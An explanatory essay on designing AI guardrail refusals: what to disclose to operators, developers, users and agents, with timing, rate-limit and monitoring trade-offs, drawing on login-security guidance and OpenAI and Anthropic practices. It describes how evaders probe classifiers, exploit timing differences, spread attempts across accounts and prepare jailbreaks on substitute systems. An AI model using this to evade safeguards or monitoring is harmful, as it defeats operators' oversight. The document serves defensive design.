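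A full record of failed checks also lets an operator help a user without disclosing the reasons for a block. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users to contact support if the system repeatedly blocks a clearly harmless request, and to include the request ID and a short description with sensitive details removed. The operator's staff could use the ID to look up every failed check, while the user sees only the ID. Someone trying to evade the checks could also complain, but that would draw a person's attention to the account. The drawback is that honest users have to wait for an answer.

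### Give outsiders a coarser report

Login pages are the standard example of a deliberately vague error message. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, describes a page that shows either "unknown username" or "incorrect password". An attacker can try usernames until the second message appears, and then only has to guess the password. If one of 1,000 possible usernames and one of 1,000 common passwords are correct, finding both takes about 1,000 attempts on average with separate messages and about 500,000 with a single message for both mistakes.

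OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet* therefore recommends the message "Login failed; Invalid user ID or password", even if the account is locked or doesn't exist. It acknowledges that vague messages can confuse legitimate users and even drive them away, and lets developers weigh this against how critical the application is. WordPress, a widely used website builder, chose more specific messages. In *Security problem*, d0rkpress (2018) complained that it told visitors whether a username existed, but WordPress's guidelines didn't treat the disclosure of usernames as a security issue.

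A vague message from a guardrail hinders honest users more than one from a login page. Someone who mistypes a password only has to check the username and password, and knows what both should be, but someone whose text breaks a rule may not know that the rule exists.

NIST's guidance is less strict than the login rule. Its control on error handling requires error messages to provide "information necessary for corrective actions without revealing information that could be exploited". It doesn't cover cases where the same fact would help both a user fix the problem and an attacker exploit it, as the name of a broken rule often does. But the control also limits error messages to people or roles the organisation chooses, so an operator can comply by giving the developer a list of the broken rules and the public only a category.

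OpenAI deliberately limits the detail in some of its reports. In its *Retrieve a safety alert*, the reason given for an alert is a "customer-safe description" derived from one of four types, such as a potentially unintended data transfer. Because the description comes from the type, it can't reveal the passage or score that triggered the alert.

When OpenAI blocks a biology or cybersecurity request, it offers advice such as focusing on a defensive outcome and leaving out unnecessary details of an attack. Everyone gets the same advice, so an evader can't learn from it how the classifier reacted to a particular text. However, an honest researcher also has to guess which detail to remove. OpenAI adds that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed.

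### Make refusals look alike

A vague message hides little if other parts of the response differ. OWASP gives the example of a login page that shows the same text for every failure but sends different status codes. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same format and response time for every refusal, so that users can't tell which component caused it. ZAP, a tool that scans websites for security flaws, applies the same advice to page titles, hidden headers and redirections on login pages.

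An operator using guardrails has more differences to hide, because the model can also refuse by itself. A filter usually returns a prewritten sentence, while the model may explain why it refused or offer a safer alternative. The operator would have to replace the model's refusals with the prewritten sentence to make the two look alike. Users would then lose the partial help that participants in the study by Zheng, Hu and colleagues preferred to a bare refusal.

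If a crashed check produces the same refusal as a violation, an honest user may rewrite a text that was fine. An operator could show "try again later" instead, provided that outsiders can't cause the crash. If they can, for example by sending a very long text, they would learn from the message that they had succeeded.

### Remove the timing signal

Response time can reveal the cause of a refusal even if the messages are identical. OWASP illustrates this with two versions of a login program. The "quick exit" version returns an error immediately if the username doesn't exist, but takes longer if it does because it also has to check the password. The safer version does the same work for every attempt.

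Open WebUI, a program for chatting with AI models, had this flaw on its sign-in page. Open WebUI's *Authentication Timing Side-Channel* reports that the page took about 150 ms to respond when an account existed and 5 ms when it didn't. The developers fixed this by checking the password against a dummy value when there was no account, which reduced the difference to less than a millisecond.

A guardrail that stops early has the same leak. If the guardrail in the earlier example starts its pattern check, classifier and judge at the same time and waits for all three, every refusal takes about 1,500 ms. This doesn't delay honest users whose texts pass, because those texts need every check anyway. But someone who makes a simple formatting mistake waits 1,500 ms for a message that could have come immediately.

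Checks on the model's reply are harder to disguise, because they can't start until the model has written something. If the reply takes 3 seconds and each round of checks takes 1.5, an input refusal arrives after 1.5 seconds and an output refusal after 6. The operator could delay every refusal to 6 seconds, but output refusals for longer replies would still arrive later. If the application shows the reply as the model writes it, a refusal that interrupts the text can only have come from an output check or a late input check.

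A random delay hides timing differences less well than a fixed release time. If the operator adds a random delay of between zero and four seconds, an attacker learns little from one response. But the average of 25 responses has a typical error of about 0.23 seconds, which is small enough to detect a difference of one second. The extra requests do give the operator more chances to notice the attempt.

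### Watch for patterns across requests

A single block is weak evidence of bad intent because it could be a false positive, but repeated blocks are much stronger evidence. Suppose a guardrail wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, an ordinary user sends 50 a day, and the operator reviews any account with at least ten blocks in a day. If the errors are independent, an ordinary user would reach ten blocks on about one day in 20 million.

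The same threshold would be unfair to people whose work resembles misuse. If the guardrail wrongly flags 30% of a security analyst's requests, the analyst would reach ten flags on 96% of days. The operator could exempt the analyst after checking who they are, or have a person read the requests before acting on the flags.

OpenAI responds to repeated flags in stages. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the process for GPT-5 and later models:

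1. A classifier assigns each request a level of risk.
2. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning.
3. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

A company that uses OpenAI's models may have thousands of customers, only one of whom sends suspicious requests. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers attach a stable, anonymised identifier to each customer's requests. OpenAI can then delay that customer's replies while it runs more checks, or block the identifier. An evader may infer from the delay that OpenAI is suspicious. OpenAI can't currently unblock individual identifiers, so a mistaken block can have severe consequences for an honest customer.

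The process is gentler for OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, staff review the activity and send warnings before suspending an individual customer, and suspensions can be appealed before the seven days end. Organisations for which OpenAI stores no data also face immediate blocks on single requests. Blocked requests and suspensions both produce the error code "cyber_policy", so a developer can't tell from the code alone which has happened.

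### Limit and slow down repeated attempts

Operators have several options short of a ban. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), for example, allows the company to warn suspected violators or to slow, limit, suspend or end their access.

OWASP describes a login lockout that starts at one second and doubles after each failure. Someone who fails three times waits a total of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 seconds. The total is 17 minutes after ten failures and 12 days after 20. A guardrail could use the same schedule, but how long honest users wait would depend on how much it tells them. A user whose text breaks three rules would wait one second if the guardrail lists every violation and seven if it reports only the first, assuming that every correction works. If it gives no reasons, the user might fail ten times and wait 17 minutes. An operator who withholds reasons should therefore allow more attempts before the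 delays begin.

Lockouts work less well for guardrails than for logins. OWASP advises developers to count failed logins by account rather than by IP address, so that an attacker can't escape the limit by switching addresses. This works when the attacker wants to enter a particular account. But someone trying to evade a classifier can reach it from any account, so if one is locked they can open another.

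Password attackers already do something similar called "password spraying", in which they try one common password on many accounts so that no account has many failures. Suppose an evader needs 10,000 flagged attempts and stays at nine a day per account to avoid the threshold of ten. They would need about 1,100 accounts to finish in a day, but only 38 to finish in 30 days. An operator can look for accounts that share payment details or send similar texts, but this further reduces users' privacy. Stricter identity checks would make each account harder to replace but would also exclude some honest users.

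Attackers can also use a limit on attempts against other people. OWASP warns that someone could lock a user out by deliberately failing to log in to the user's account. Similarly, an outsider might plant text in a document that triggers the guardrail each time an AI agent reads it. If those blocks count against the user, the outsider could get the user's account suspended. The operator should count them separately from blocks caused by what the user wrote.

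### Anthropic's arrangement in 2026

Anthropic combines one category per refusal with a public account of its rules, charges for some refusals and wider access for verified professionals.

The public account covers the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic divides requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, denial-of-service attacks | Block |
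| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, installing security updates | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Unlike a report of which rule a request broke, the published account of these rules is the same for everyone, and sending more requests doesn't add to it. A penetration tester can learn from it in advance that Fable 5 will probably refuse, and a programmer whose debugging request fails can conclude that the refusal was probably a mistake. An evader learns what Anthropic wants to block, but not which texts the classifier gets wrong. A report on a particular request gives evidence about how the classifier behaves, and each new submission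 can produce more. In the model of a lock with several dials, an evader who has read the published rules knows what the dials are, but needs a report to learn that a particular dial is in the wrong position.

The classifiers also block more than harmful requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this extra coverage a "safety margin" and says the company made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. An evader who gets slightly past the classifier may therefore reach only content that was probably harmless. The margin also causes more refusals for honest users, who can't learn from the published rules which words to change.

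In early June 2026, Anthropic stopped billing developers when Claude refused a request before writing anything. By September it was billing for such refusals in three categories: biological harm, help with competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it charges only in categories where it measures few false positives. Cybersecurity refusals remain free unless the model has already started its reply. This fits the wide safety margin for cybersecurity, since a charge would fall on many developers doing ordinary work. Every refusal, billed or not, counts towards the developer's rate limit.

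The charge is probably a weak deterrent by itself. Anthropic's sample refusal has 412 input tokens, or pieces of words. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, one refusal would cost about 0.4 cents and 100,000 would cost $412. An honest developer would barely notice the charge, and a serious attacker could afford it. Charging for only some refusals can also reveal why a request was refused. This doesn't matter for Anthropic, which already discloses the category, but an operator who keeps categories secret would need to charge for all refusals or none.

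Some security work is legitimate only if the person has permission to do it, and a classifier can't determine from the request whether they do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* addresses this with three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The lowest covers defensive work such as malware analysis and is open to individuals. The second covers authorised penetration testing, and the third covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Only organisations can apply for the upper two. Denial-of-service attacks and extortion remain prohibited at every level.

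Applicants must prove their identity, and most must accept data retention. Anthropic aims to decide on lowest-level applications within two days and second-level ones within two weeks, though second-level reviews were taking longer. Approved users may still be blocked by mistake. OpenAI has a similar programme, in which approval covers a particular person or organisation, project and model.

Verified access changes which requests pass, and an operator could also use it to decide who gets detailed reports. For example, a verified analyst could see the flagged passage, while an anonymous user sees only the label "cyber". If the analyst misused the information, the operator would know whose account to investigate.

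### The case for and against secrecy

One argument against withholding reasons is that it only delays determined attackers, so vague refusals mainly hurt honest users. Davies and colleagues got past two deployed classifiers using only a signal that their inputs had been flagged. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

The reply is that delay helps if someone is watching. Suppose each block has an independent 1% chance of leading the operator to stop the attacker. The chance of still being undetected after n blocks is:

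0.99ⁿ

The attacker's chance of escaping notice is 97% after three blocks, about the average when the system reports every broken rule in the ten-rule lock with four settings per rule. It falls to 86% after the 15 blocks expected when the system reports only the first broken rule. After 500 blocks it is below 1%, and bare verdicts would lead to far more than 500. Withholding every reason can therefore protect a system with good monitoring, while hiding all but the first broken rule adds only a little protection. If the draft breaks just one of ten known rules, the attacker has about a 95% chance of escaping notice even with bare verdicts.

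Delay also gives the operator time to repair the filter. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

Attackers can also avoid detection without using many accounts. Some prepare on a substitute system, as in one of the attacks by McKenzie and colleagues, so the operator sees none of that preparation. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others may need only one attempt. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks gives higher scores to techniques that work on the first or second try and to those that are already public.

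Secrecy is most useful for rules where one successful attempt could do serious harm and the operator monitors attempts. It has almost no benefit for a rule about a missing phone number.

### What to disclose to whom

The table below is a synthesis of the login guidance, the companies' practices and the query counts. It involves a good deal of judgement, and no standard or company prescribes it. "Severe misuse" means requests for things such as ransomware or biological weapons.

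| Reader or response | Format or business rule | Privacy rule | Severe misuse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | All results, scores and passages | All results, with personal data masked | All results, open to a few staff |
| Application developer | Full list with passages | Full list with the type and position of the data | One broad category and a request ID |
| User | Up to four corrections | The kind of data to remove | A fixed refusal, a link to the published rules and a way to appeal |
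| AI agent | Every requirement it can meet, or only the prohibition if there is one | The kind of data to remove, or a masked text | An instruction to stop, with no hint |
| Repeated attempts | A generous limit | A warning, then delays | Linked monitoring, a low limit, human review and suspension |

If a text breaks rules from several columns, the strictest column should decide the whole report. Suppose a request for ransomware also exceeds the length limit. Reporting only the length would lead the user to shorten a request that can never pass. Reporting both violations would help an evader fix the length without helping an honest user.

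Even with the disclosure limits in the table, users will soon recognise an unexplained refusal as a sign of severe misuse if the guardrail explains all ordinary violations. Disclosing a broad category such as "cyber" therefore gives away little more. An evader would gain more from learning the passage, the score and the component that caused the block.

The developer's column also depends on the operator being able to identify who owns the application. If anyone can open a developer account in a minute, developers should get the same report as users for severe misuse.

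### Two requests

Suppose a clinic employee submits an appointment reminder that contains a patient's record number and lacks the clinic's phone number. The guardrail runs every check and stores the results with the record number masked. The employee sees: "Not sent. Remove the record number and add the clinic's phone number." She makes both corrections, and the second submission passes. If she had missed one, she could have tried again without a charge or delay. A colleague who wanted to leak patient data would learn from the message that the guardrail recognises record numbers, but could have guessed that.

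Suppose someone asks a public chatbot for a program that encrypts a hospital's files and demands payment. The guardrail again stores every result, but the user sees only a fixed refusal, the category "cyber", a link to the published rules and a request ID. The refusal takes the same time whichever input check caused it. If variations of the request arrive from the same account or several related ones, the operator slows those requests, has a person review them and suspends the accounts.

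An IT worker whose clinic has just suffered such an attack might get the same refusal when he pastes in the ransom note and asks for help with the server logs. The published rules list log analysis and incident response as benign, so he can tell the block is probably a mistake, but not which words caused it. He could remove the ransom note and try again, send the request ID to support, or apply for verified access, which might take two days. If the service can pass his request to another model allowed to answer, he could start restoring the files much sooner.
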